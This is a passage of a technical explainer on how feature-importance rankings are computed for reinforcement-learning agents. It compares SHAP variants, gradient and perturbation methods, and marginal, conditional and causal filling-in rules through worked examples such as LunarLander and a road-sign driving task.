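# Reliability of feature-importance rankings for reinforcement-learning agents

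## How feature importance is computed for a reinforcement-learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment so as to collect reward. Most modern agents choose their actions with a neural network, and people can't tell which inputs drive a given choice just by reading the network's weights. Feature-attribution methods try to identify these inputs by scoring each input, or feature, for its contribution to one output of the trained network. Averaging the scores over many situations gives an importance ranking, which lists the agent's features from most to least influential.

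*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical use of feature-importance scores. Bots in a NetEase fighting game kept striking twice before a special move that expert players start after one strike. Scores from SHAP, a family of attribution methods, pointed to a flag for whether the move was available, which was wrongly set to zero. The cause turned out to be a programming bug. Such uses assume that the scores reflect what the agent depends on and that they don't change with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in training. How far these assumptions hold depends a good deal on how the scores are computed.

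### The agent and the states it visits

In LunarLander, a small simulated task, a lander starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to come down on a pad. At every time step the agent observes the state of the environment. The official documentation, Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, lists eight numbers that make up the state, and these are the features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt angle, angular velocity, and two flags for whether each leg is touching the ground. In the continuous version of the task, the agent responds with two numbers, one for the main engine's throttle and one for the side boosters. In the discrete version, it picks one of four actions: do nothing, or fire one of three engines. The rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action, is the policy, usually written $\pi$.

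After each step the environment pays out a reward. It is higher when the lander is close to the pad, slow and upright. Firing the main engine costs 0.3 points per frame, and a safe landing or a crash adds or subtracts 100. Training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible. The return from step $t$ is the sum of all later rewards, which Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write as

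$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value function $v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent keeps following $\pi$. Many agents carry a learned estimate of it next to the policy, so there is often more than one output to explain.

Explaining a policy requires choosing states at which to explain it. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's inputs violate the usual statistical assumption that a model's inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. One reason is that they come in sequences, so the lander's state at step 51 depends on its state at step 50. Engelhardt and colleagues logged about 1,700 states from ten landings, which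 presumably hold a good deal less information than 1,700 independent draws would.

For another, the policy itself decides which states occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at time $t$ when policy $\pi$ has been acting since the start, and average it over the $T$ steps of an episode:

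$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t .$$

The visited-state distribution is the distribution of states the agent encounters. It depends on the environment as well as the policy, and in a complex environment the only way to sample from it is to run the agent.

Small differences between policies can compound. Ross and colleagues consider a learner that copies an expert and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits. In the worst case, the learner makes $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps, because one mistake can carry it into states the expert never showed it. If mistakes did not compound, it would make about $T\epsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the worst case is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. So two policies that agree on almost all of one set of states may still generate quite different data for an attribution method to average over.

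### Shapley values

The best-known way to divide credit among features comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to share a payoff among players who had earned it together. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of $n$ players, and let $v(\mathcal{C})$ be the payoff that a subset of them, a coalition $\mathcal{C}$, would get without the rest. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\mathcal{C} \subseteq \mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|\mathcal{C}|!\,(n-|\mathcal{C}|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(\mathcal{C}\cup\{i\}) - v(\mathcal{C})\bigr].$$

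The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining $\mathcal{C}$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $\mathcal{C}$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore player $i$'s average contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can, so if the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always completes the majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, regardless of how many seats it holds.

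Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Nullity:** a player who never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two.

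In explanations of an agent's action, the players are the features, and the payoff $v(\mathcal{C})$ is the policy's output in the current state when only the features in $\mathcal{C}$ are known. This output could be the throttle or the probability of firing the main engine. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the action the agent takes and its average action.

The policy network needs all eight numbers at once, so it has no output for a partial coalition until someone chooses values for the hidden features. One can draw values regardless of the known features (marginal filling-in) or values consistent with them (conditional filling-in), and the scores can differ. The amount of computation can also be a problem, because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Eight features make 256 coalitions, which is manageable. The simulated four-legged robot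 Ant, another agent that Engelhardt and colleagues studied, observes 27 features, which make about 134 million coalitions for every state.

### KernelSHAP, step by step

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a framework for approximating the Shapley values of a model's output. Its KernelSHAP method treats the model as a black box, so it only needs to feed in inputs and read the outputs. Engelhardt and colleagues describe the procedure for an agent roughly as follows.

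1. Run the agent for some episodes and log the states. Keep a random sample of them, or the centres of clusters, as background data.
2. Take a state $x$ to explain, and sample $M$ coalitions. Write each as a vector $z$ with one entry per feature, 1 for known and 0 for hidden.
3. Turn each $z$ into a complete input $h(z)$. Known features keep their values from $x$, and hidden features get values from the background data.
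4. Feed each input to the policy and record the action $f(h(z))$.
5. Fit the linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j$ to these actions by weighted least squares. The coefficients $\phi_j$ are the SHAP values.

The weights in the last step are what tie the regression to Shapley's formula. With $J$ features, a coalition of size $|z|$ gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{J-1}{\binom{J}{|z|}\,|z|\,(J-|z|)} .$$

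For LunarLander's eight features, a coalition with one or seven known features has weight 0.125, and a coalition with four has a twentieth of that, 0.00625. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fit must match both exactly, which enforces efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all coalitions with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values. Sampling only some coalitions gives an approximation.

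For example, suppose a toy policy with two features sets the side-booster command to $0.5\,v_x + 2\,\theta$, where $v_x$ is horizontal velocity and $\theta$ is tilt. The state to explain has $v_x = 0.4$ and $\theta = 0.1$, and the background data consist of a single state with $v_x = 0$ and $\theta = 0.05$.

| Known features | Input to the policy $(v_x, \theta)$ | Command |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0.05) | 0.1 |
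| velocity | (0.4, 0.05) | 0.3 |
| tilt | (0, 0.1) | 0.2 |
| both | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.4 |

The linear model that fits all four rows is $g(z) = 0.1 + 0.2\,z_{v} + 0.1\,z_{\theta}$. Velocity gets twice the score of tilt, even though its coefficient in the policy is only a quarter as large. The scores follow Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. Each score is the feature's coefficient in the policy multiplied by the difference between the feature's value in this state and its background average. Different background data would change the scores even if the policy stayed the same.

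Because the method draws coalitions and background values at random, two runs on the same state can give somewhat different scores. Each action dimension has its own set of scores, so an agent that uses eight features to control two engines gets sixteen scores per state.

### Gradients, perturbations and permutations

Other methods avoid coalitions altogether. The cheapest is to take the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. The gradient can miss features that matter, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero. A policy that already commands full throttle can be in the same position: a slightly lower altitude changes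 nothing, although a much higher one would. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

These scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to compute them. They depend on the baseline. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, calculate scores of (1/2, 1/2) with the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the baseline (1, 0). Integrated gradients can also differ from Shapley values computed with the same baseline. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley method gives each feature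 half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, which seems right. Two respectable methods can therefore rank the features of one policy differently without either being wrong.

Perturbation methods alter one part of the input and measure how much the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) did this for agents that play video games from the screen image. They blurred a small patch of the current frame and scored the patch by half the squared change in the policy's logits, the raw numbers that the network turns into action probabilities. Doing the same for the value estimate gave a second map, which often highlighted different regions. The method also works on a list of features, but altering one feature at a time can hide the output's dependence on a pair of them. If a policy outputs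 $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both features score zero, whereas Shapley values with a zero baseline would give each a score of one half.

Permutation importance scores a feature over a whole dataset rather than for a single decision. The method shuffles the feature's values across the examples and measures how much worse the model does. Shuffling preserves the values' overall distribution but removes their information about each example. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on a feature as the expected loss with the feature shuffled divided by the expected loss with it intact. A reliance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference to the expected loss, and 2 means that the loss doubles. An agent has no labelled right answers from which to compute a loss, so the user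 has to choose a substitute, such as the change in the agent's actions or the drop in its return.

### From local scores to a ranking

A SHAP value belongs to one feature, one action dimension and one state. The usual way to get a ranking is to average the sizes of the scores over $N$ states:

$$\text{FI}_{j,a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi^{(n)}_{j,a}\bigr| .$$

Taking the absolute value keeps opposite effects from cancelling. Left and right tilts have opposite effects on the policy's use of the side boosters, so a plain average could make tilt look irrelevant even if the policy responds to it constantly.

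With several action dimensions there is a further problem, since the dimensions may vary over very different ranges. Engelhardt and colleagues divide by the standard deviation $\sigma(a_i)$ of each action dimension before averaging over all $A$ of them:

$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{\text{FI}_{j,a_i}}{\sigma(a_i)} .$$

Dividing each score by the standard deviation of its action before averaging can change the ranking. Suppose the main-engine command has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the side-booster command has one of 0.1. Vertical velocity has mean absolute scores of 0.20 for the main engine and 0.01 for the side boosters, while tilt has 0.05 and 0.06. A plain average ranks vertical velocity first, at 0.105 to 0.055. With the division, tilt ranks first, at 0.35 to 0.25. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first measures influence in raw units of action and the second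 measures influence relative to how much each action normally varies.

Averaging over states can also hide features that matter only briefly. The leg-contact flags may matter a great deal at touchdown and hardly at all before it. If a flag scores 0.5 in the last 10 steps of a 170-step landing and zero before then, its average is about 0.03, which ranks it below a feature that scores 0.05 at every step. The ranking measures a feature's typical influence on the action across the states the agent visits, so a rarely used feature can rank low even if it decides whether the lander crashes.

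### Faithfulness and stability

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the policy depends on. Stability is how little a ranking changes when a given condition changes. A claim of stability has to name the condition, because a ranking may stay the same when the estimator is rerun but change with a new training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run) or a new environment. Xiong and colleagues use "stability" more narrowly, for explanations that stay largely the same when the input changes slightly. Their measure is the largest ratio of relative change in the explanation to relative change in the input, over a neighbourhood of the original state.

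A method can do well on one property and badly on the other. Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Their own method, TabularSHAP, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the agent's logged behaviour and computes SHAP values for the trees. It was the best at identifying features whose removal changed the agent's choices. However, its explanations were more than twice as sensitive to small input changes as those from integrated gradients (30.7 versus 13.7).

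A stable ranking can still be unfaithful. Listing the features in alphabetical order, for example, gives the same result every time, whatever the agent has learned. Real methods can have a similar problem. Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment on guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method for image classifiers, in which researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. The importance maps looked much the same afterwards, so they can't have depended much on what the network had learned.

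Faithful attributions can also be unstable when what they describe changes. If a policy cuts its engines the moment a leg touches the ground, accurate scores must change abruptly at that moment. Fisher and colleagues explain that one well-performing model may rely heavily on a feature that another, equally accurate model barely uses. Two agents trained on the same task could differ in this way, and a faithful method should then rank their features differently.

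## Three things a score can explain, and two ways to hide a feature

To judge whether a ranking is faithful, readers need to know which quantity the scores divide among the features and what the calculation substitutes for the features it hides. Published work is often vague about this. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) found that earlier researchers had applied SHAP sometimes to an agent's policy and sometimes to its value function, without working out what the scores mean for an agent. Their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), has a separate formula for each quantity the scores can explain.

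### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In the 2025 version of the framework, Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (what it does), its outcomes (the return it collects) and predictions (estimates of that return, by the agent or an observer). They apply the same Shapley formula to all three and change only the payoff of a coalition, which they call the characteristic function.

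For behaviour, the payoff is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent knows only the features in $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid S_{\mathcal{C}}=s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s'\mid s_{\mathcal{C}})\,\pi(s',a).$$

Here $p^\pi(s'\mid s_{\mathcal{C}})$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given the known features. The formula averages the policy's action probabilities over the visited states that match the current state on those features. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to the known features comes closer to the original policy in mean squared error. For continuous actions, the policy's mean action replaces the action probability.

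Averaging probabilities also avoids the easy mistake of averaging the numbers assigned to discrete actions. If a program numbers LunarLander's four actions from 0 to 3, the average of action 0 and action 2 is action 1, which fires a different engine.

Behaviour scores measure how the action varies with the features, so if a policy always takes the same action, there is no variation to attribute to any feature. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an example from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One trained agent took a single action throughout its recorded games, and every feature's SHAP score was negligible.

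For outcomes, the payoff is an expected return:

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr].$$

The policy $\mu$ uses the probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(\mathcal{C})$ in state $s$ and matches the original policy in all other states. A feature gets credit only if knowing it changes what the agent does in $s$ and that change affects the return.

For predictions, the payoff is the average of the value estimate $\hat v^\pi$ over the states that match the known features:

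$$\hat v_s^\pi(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v^\pi(S)\mid S_{\mathcal{C}}=s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr].$$

Nobody acts differently in this calculation. It only asks how well one could guess the return from partial information.

### The road signs

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles. The reward is −1 for each turn and +10 for arriving, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route, but turning right at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1.

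The scores depend on what the car does when it can't see part of a sign. Agent A follows the arrow if it sees one and otherwise turns at random. Agent B can also go by the distance, turning right at 10 miles and left at 2, and turns at random only if it sees neither feature.

At the first junction, seeing the arrow raises agent A's probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, whether or not it sees the distance. Direction therefore gets a behaviour score of 0.5, and distance gets 0. For agent B, either feature alone is enough to raise the probability to 1, so each gets 0.25. The outcome scores are zero for both agents because the return is 8 whichever way the car turns.

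At the second junction the turn matters. A random choice earns $(9-1)/2 = 4$ on average. Agent A's expected return is 9 if it sees both features or only the arrow, and 4 if it sees only the distance or nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives

$$\phi_{\text{dir}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(9-4)+(9-4)\bigr] = 5, \qquad \phi_{\text{dist}} = \tfrac12\bigl[(4-4)+(9-9)\bigr] = 0.$$

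Agent B earns 9 from the distance alone, so each feature gets $\tfrac12[(9-4)+(9-9)] = 2.5$.

An observer who predicts the return without seeing a sign would guess 8.5, the average over the two junctions. Either feature is enough to tell the junctions apart, so each scores −0.25 at the first and 0.25 at the second.

| Target | First junction (direction, distance) | Second junction (direction, distance) |
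|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, agent A | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Behaviour, agent B | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Outcome, agent A | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Outcome, agent B | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prediction | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The behaviour rows refer to the probability of the turn that the car actually takes.

### Why explaining the value function doesn't explain performance

Explaining the value function doesn't reveal which features help the agent, even though the function estimates how well the agent will do. Beechey and colleagues show this in their 2023 paper, using a grid in which the best move is north from every square. Moving north is worth 8 from the two squares with $y = 1$ and 9 from the two squares nearer the goal. With no features known, the prediction is 8.5, and learning that $y = 1$ lowers it to 8, so $y$ gets a score of −0.5. The outcome scores are zero because the agent would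 go north and earn 8 whichever features it could see.

The value function predicts the return of the original policy, which receives every feature. Hiding a feature from the value function doesn't hide it from the policy, so the calculation doesn't measure how much worse the agent would perform without it.

Prediction scores can also understate a feature's importance. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so its value function is zero in every position. All nine squares therefore get prediction scores of zero, even when the opponent threatens to complete a line and the agent has to block it. In that position, the outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks, which the agent uses to decide where to play.

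A feature's scores for behaviour, outcome and prediction can even differ in sign. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with two-letter codes made of As and Bs. After a first guess of AA, a clue that one letter is in the right place leaves AB and BA as the possible codes. The clue guides the next guess and improves the return, so it gets large positive scores for behaviour and outcome. Its prediction score is large and negative because a clue of zero would have left only one possible code.

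Explaining the policy isn't a reliable substitute for explaining outcomes either. In one square of another grid, the $x$ coordinate has a higher behaviour score than $y$ for the best action, but the two contribute equally to the return because knowing $x$ also makes the worst action more likely. Outcome scores can also be negative. In a five-square grid from the 2025 paper, the agent's expected return from one square is 6.83 when it knows neither coordinate and 6.5 when it knows only $y$, because $y$ alone makes a wrong move more likely. A ranking by absolute size would treat this reduction in return as importance.

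The targets also behave differently when one averages over states. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with their formulas, the plain average of a feature's behaviour or prediction scores over the visited-state distribution is always zero. At the road signs, direction's score for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. A ranking for these two targets therefore contains no information unless one takes absolute values before averaging. Outcome scores don't have to average to zero. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides a feature in every state at once, and for one small grid it gives 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$.

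Outcome scores take the most computation because each coalition needs its own estimate of the return. Exact calculation is practical only up to roughly the size of a 4-by-4 Minesweeper board, which has about 175,000 states. FastSVERL, the approximation method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps the same definitions of behaviour and outcome.

### Matching actions or matching rewards

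In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim that explaining an agent's actions is the wrong goal. Most attribution methods look for the inputs that determine or reproduce the action, an approach Yang and colleagues call action matching. Suppose a car avoids an oncoming vehicle by steering left by 0.12, but steering left by 0.15 would have avoided it equally well and earned the same reward. An explanation that accounts for the exact angle may pick out inputs that have no bearing on avoiding the collision. An agent may also move right either to catch one ball or to dodge another, and action matching would give the same explanation for both because the action is identical.

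The alternative, RL-in-RL, trains a second agent to mask the first agent's camera image. The second agent does well if the original policy earns the same reward with the masked image as with the full one. A penalty keeps the unmasked area small. The second agent has to learn the mask by trial and error because the environment's reward function is a black box that provides no gradients.

Yang and colleagues tested the method in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards speed and staying on the right side of the lane. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line, while RL-in-RL mostly highlighted the right white line. The researchers then removed the lines one at a time. The policy's return stayed about the same without the yellow line, fell slightly without the left line and fell sharply without the right one.

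This is good evidence that the yellow line matters little for the return, but it's less clear that action matching was wrong to highlight it. The action-matching masks reproduced the policy's actions more closely when the road had extra yellow lines and less closely when it had none. This suggests that the policy's exact steering depends on the yellow line. If so, the line is like the arrow at the first junction, with a behaviour score but almost no outcome score. Yang and colleagues also retrained a policy on roads without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. They take this to show that the highlight was irrelevant, but a network can respond to something that was absent from its training.

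The reward-based method was not consistently better in video games either. In Seaquest, a policy that could see only the unmasked pixels scored 2,561 with RL-in-RL and 2,357 with action matching. In Space Invaders, it scored 738 and 740, respectively. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that action matching helps users predict what an agent will do. An engineer who wants to know why a car's steering is jerky needs an explanation of the difference between 0.12 and 0.15, while one deciding which camera to back up probably cares more about the return.

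A score that explains reward also depends on how many steps of reward it covers. The basic version of RL-in-RL matches the reward of a single step, so it may miss later consequences. A ten-step version highlighted the same lines, but further ahead on the road.

### Marginal and conditional filling-in

Agents A and B differ in what they do without the arrow. The same difference can arise from a single policy, just by changing how the calculation fills in hidden features. Marginal filling-in ignores the known values, and conditional filling-in respects them:

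$$v_{\text{marg}}(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s_{\mathcal{C}}, S_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S)\mid S_{\mathcal{C}} = s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr],$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of hidden features.

Suppose the car's policy reads the arrow and ignores the distance. At the first junction, with only "10 miles" known, marginal filling-in takes the arrow from either sign with equal probability, so the car turns right half the time, as agent A does. Conditional filling-in uses only signs that say 10 miles, all of which point right, so the car always turns right, as agent B does. Direction's score at the second junction can therefore be 5 or 2.5 depending only on the filling-in rule.

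The marginal and conditional rules agree when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, so KernelSHAP fills in hidden features from their marginal distribution. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold".

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal filling-in is the right definition, not an approximation to conditional filling-in. Their example is the function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, with two binary features that are always equal and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The function does not depend on $x_2$, but under conditional filling-in, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets a score of $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is 0.25 when both features are 1. Under marginal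 filling-in, $x_2$ gets zero. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the general result that marginal Shapley values are always zero for an input that the function does not depend on.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal formula on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, so to find out what one input does, one should set it by hand and leave the others unchanged. This breaks the input's correlation with the others, as the marginal formula does. The argument needs no assumptions about causes in the outside world because, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains, the intervention is on the values in the computer, not on the things they describe.

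Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for how much credit leaks. Take a linear model with weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The conditional score of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2).$$

If the model ignores the first feature, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, the score is still $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$.

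This can change a ranking. Suppose a lander's side-booster command is its tilt plus 0.2 times its angular velocity, and the policy never reads horizontal velocity. Let all three features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Horizontal velocity has a correlation of 0.9 with tilt, and angular velocity is independent of both. The average absolute scores are then:

| Feature | Weight in the policy | Marginal | Conditional |
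|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Angular velocity | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Horizontal velocity | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Conditional filling-in ranks a feature that the policy never reads above one that it does.

The case for conditional filling-in is that marginal filling-in can combine values that never occur together. In LunarLander, for example, it can produce a state in which the craft is high above the ground but both legs are touching the ground. The network was not trained on such states, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, and the score includes that output in its average.

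The road signs show how much this can matter. The car only ever sees "right, 10" and "left, 2", but marginal filling-in also feeds the network "right, 2" and "left, 10". Let the network turn right with probability $p$ at the first of these impossible signs and $q$ at the second. At the first junction, the marginal behaviour scores work out as

$$\phi_{\text{dir}} = \frac{1+p-q}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1-p+q}{4}.$$

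The arrow gets all the credit when $p=1$ and $q=0$, and the distance gets it all when $p=0$ and $q=1$. Two cars that drive identically can therefore get opposite rankings. Conditional filling-in gives each feature 0.25 in both cases. The two networks read different inputs, but the cars' driving doesn't reveal this, so which result is better depends on the question being asked.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) regard this sensitivity as a serious flaw. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned over $50,000, then fine-tuned it to reduce its dependence on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal scores can hide a bias. A defender of the marginal rule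 could answer that zero is correct because the second network no longer uses the column for sex and gets the same information from other columns.

Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, and in the outliers the first five readings were centred on the opposite value. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation counted as wrong if those five features didn't get the five largest scores. Marginal explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with minimal noise and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level, because they combined values from different normal points, which itself created outliers. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The test shows that marginal scores can be a poor guide to why a point is unusual, but not quite that they misdescribe the detector,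 which did respond that way to the artificial points.

Researchers still disagree about the marginal and conditional rules. Rozenfeld considers the marginal rule's problems practical, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, but the conditional rule's problem fundamental, because it treats correlation as causation in both directions. But *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, describes marginal scores as misleading when features are highly dependent, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) holds that they overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of the data's statistical structure. Rozenfeld also reports a compromise from earlier literature, which is to use marginal filling-in to explain the model and conditional filling-in to explore relationships in the data.

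Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional rule for agents. They argue that trained networks tend to use every input a little, so guaranteeing a score of zero to inputs the network ignores rarely matters. They also argue that an action chosen in an impossible state has no clear meaning. The first argument seems weaker for a ranking than for a single score, because an input the network barely uses can still rank high if it correlates with one the network relies on.

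The conditional rule is also harder to apply. With continuous features, hardly any logged state matches the known values exactly, so one needs a model of $p^\pi(s'\mid s_{\mathcal{C}})$, and errors in that model affect the scores. A paper's software may not follow the rule in its formula. Qian and colleagues define their scores conditionally and then call SHAP in their algorithm, but Beechey and colleagues describe the SHAP package as using the marginal rule, so a reader would have to check the code to find out which rule was used.

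### Causal filling-in and the robot lever

A further option, causal SHAP (Heskes and colleagues, 2020), uses knowledge of which features physically affect which others. Setting a feature changes the features downstream of it but not those upstream. Causal SHAP models an intervention on the physical system, whereas Janzing and colleagues intervene on numbers inside the computer.

Consider a robot arm in which a joint angle determines the distance from the gripper to a lever. Scale both features so that they are always equal and average zero, and let both be 1 in the current state. The scores for the joint angle and the distance are then:

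| The policy reads only | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the joint angle | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| the distance | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Causal filling-in gives the joint angle credit for its effect on the distance, but gives the distance no credit for the joint angle. So compared with marginal filling-in, it shifts credit from effects towards causes.

*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared the two methods on a real robotic arm trained to move a lever to a target angle. The agent observed eight features: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It controlled the three joints and the gripper. Remman and colleagues recorded 15 test episodes and explained the agent's decisions at three moments,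 when it was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. For causal SHAP, they placed the joint angles before the distances and the gripper opening in the causal order, and the lever's current angle last.

KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, and causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. During the pull, the two distances made up over half of the total KernelSHAP score for three of the four actions. KernelSHAP scored the lever's current angle much higher at the moment of grasping, whereas causal SHAP ranked it lowest overall. The target angle, which has no causal link to the other features, scored about the same under both.

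The agent, the states and the actions were the same, so most of the difference, apart from sampling error, comes from the filling-in rule. Remman and colleagues think the causal scores fit human intuition better, because the joints are what the agent controls. But they call the low score for the lever's angle curious, since controlling the arm surely requires information about where the lever is. They suggest that causal SHAP had passed some of the angle's credit to features higher in the ordering. The ordering wasn't entirely right, because the software required them to list the joints as causes of the gripper opening. Three moments from one agent can't establish which method is better, and agreement with intuition doesn't show what the network uses.

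### When two rankings are comparable

A disagreement between two rankings is evidence of a difference between the agents only if both rankings explain the same output and fill in hidden features the same way. If one paper ranks features by their effect on a lander's throttle and another by their effect on its value estimate, the lists can differ even for the same lander. A KernelSHAP ranking and a conditional one can also differ for the same lander, because they fill in hidden features differently. Agreement can mislead too, because two features that share credit under one rule may rank close together whichever of them the network uses. A usable report of a ranking would therefore include the output it explains, the rule the software used to fill in hidden features, and the states that supplied the replacement values.

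## Whether the ranking matches what the policy uses

A ranking can be wrong about an agent even when everyone agrees on which output it explains and how it fills in hidden features. Nobody has the correct ranking to compare it with, so researchers test it by removing features. Removing a high-ranked feature should change the agent's behaviour or performance, while removing a low-ranked one should change little. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test for agents as removing the inputs that the explanation picks out and treating a larger drop in performance as evidence for the explanation.

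### Hiding one feature at a time

Engelhardt and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind for SHAP. They used LunarLander and five simulated robots that have to move forward quickly. For each task they:

1. ran the trained agent for ten episodes and drew 1,000 states as background data for KernelSHAP;
2. computed SHAP values for 1,000 states from ten other episodes;
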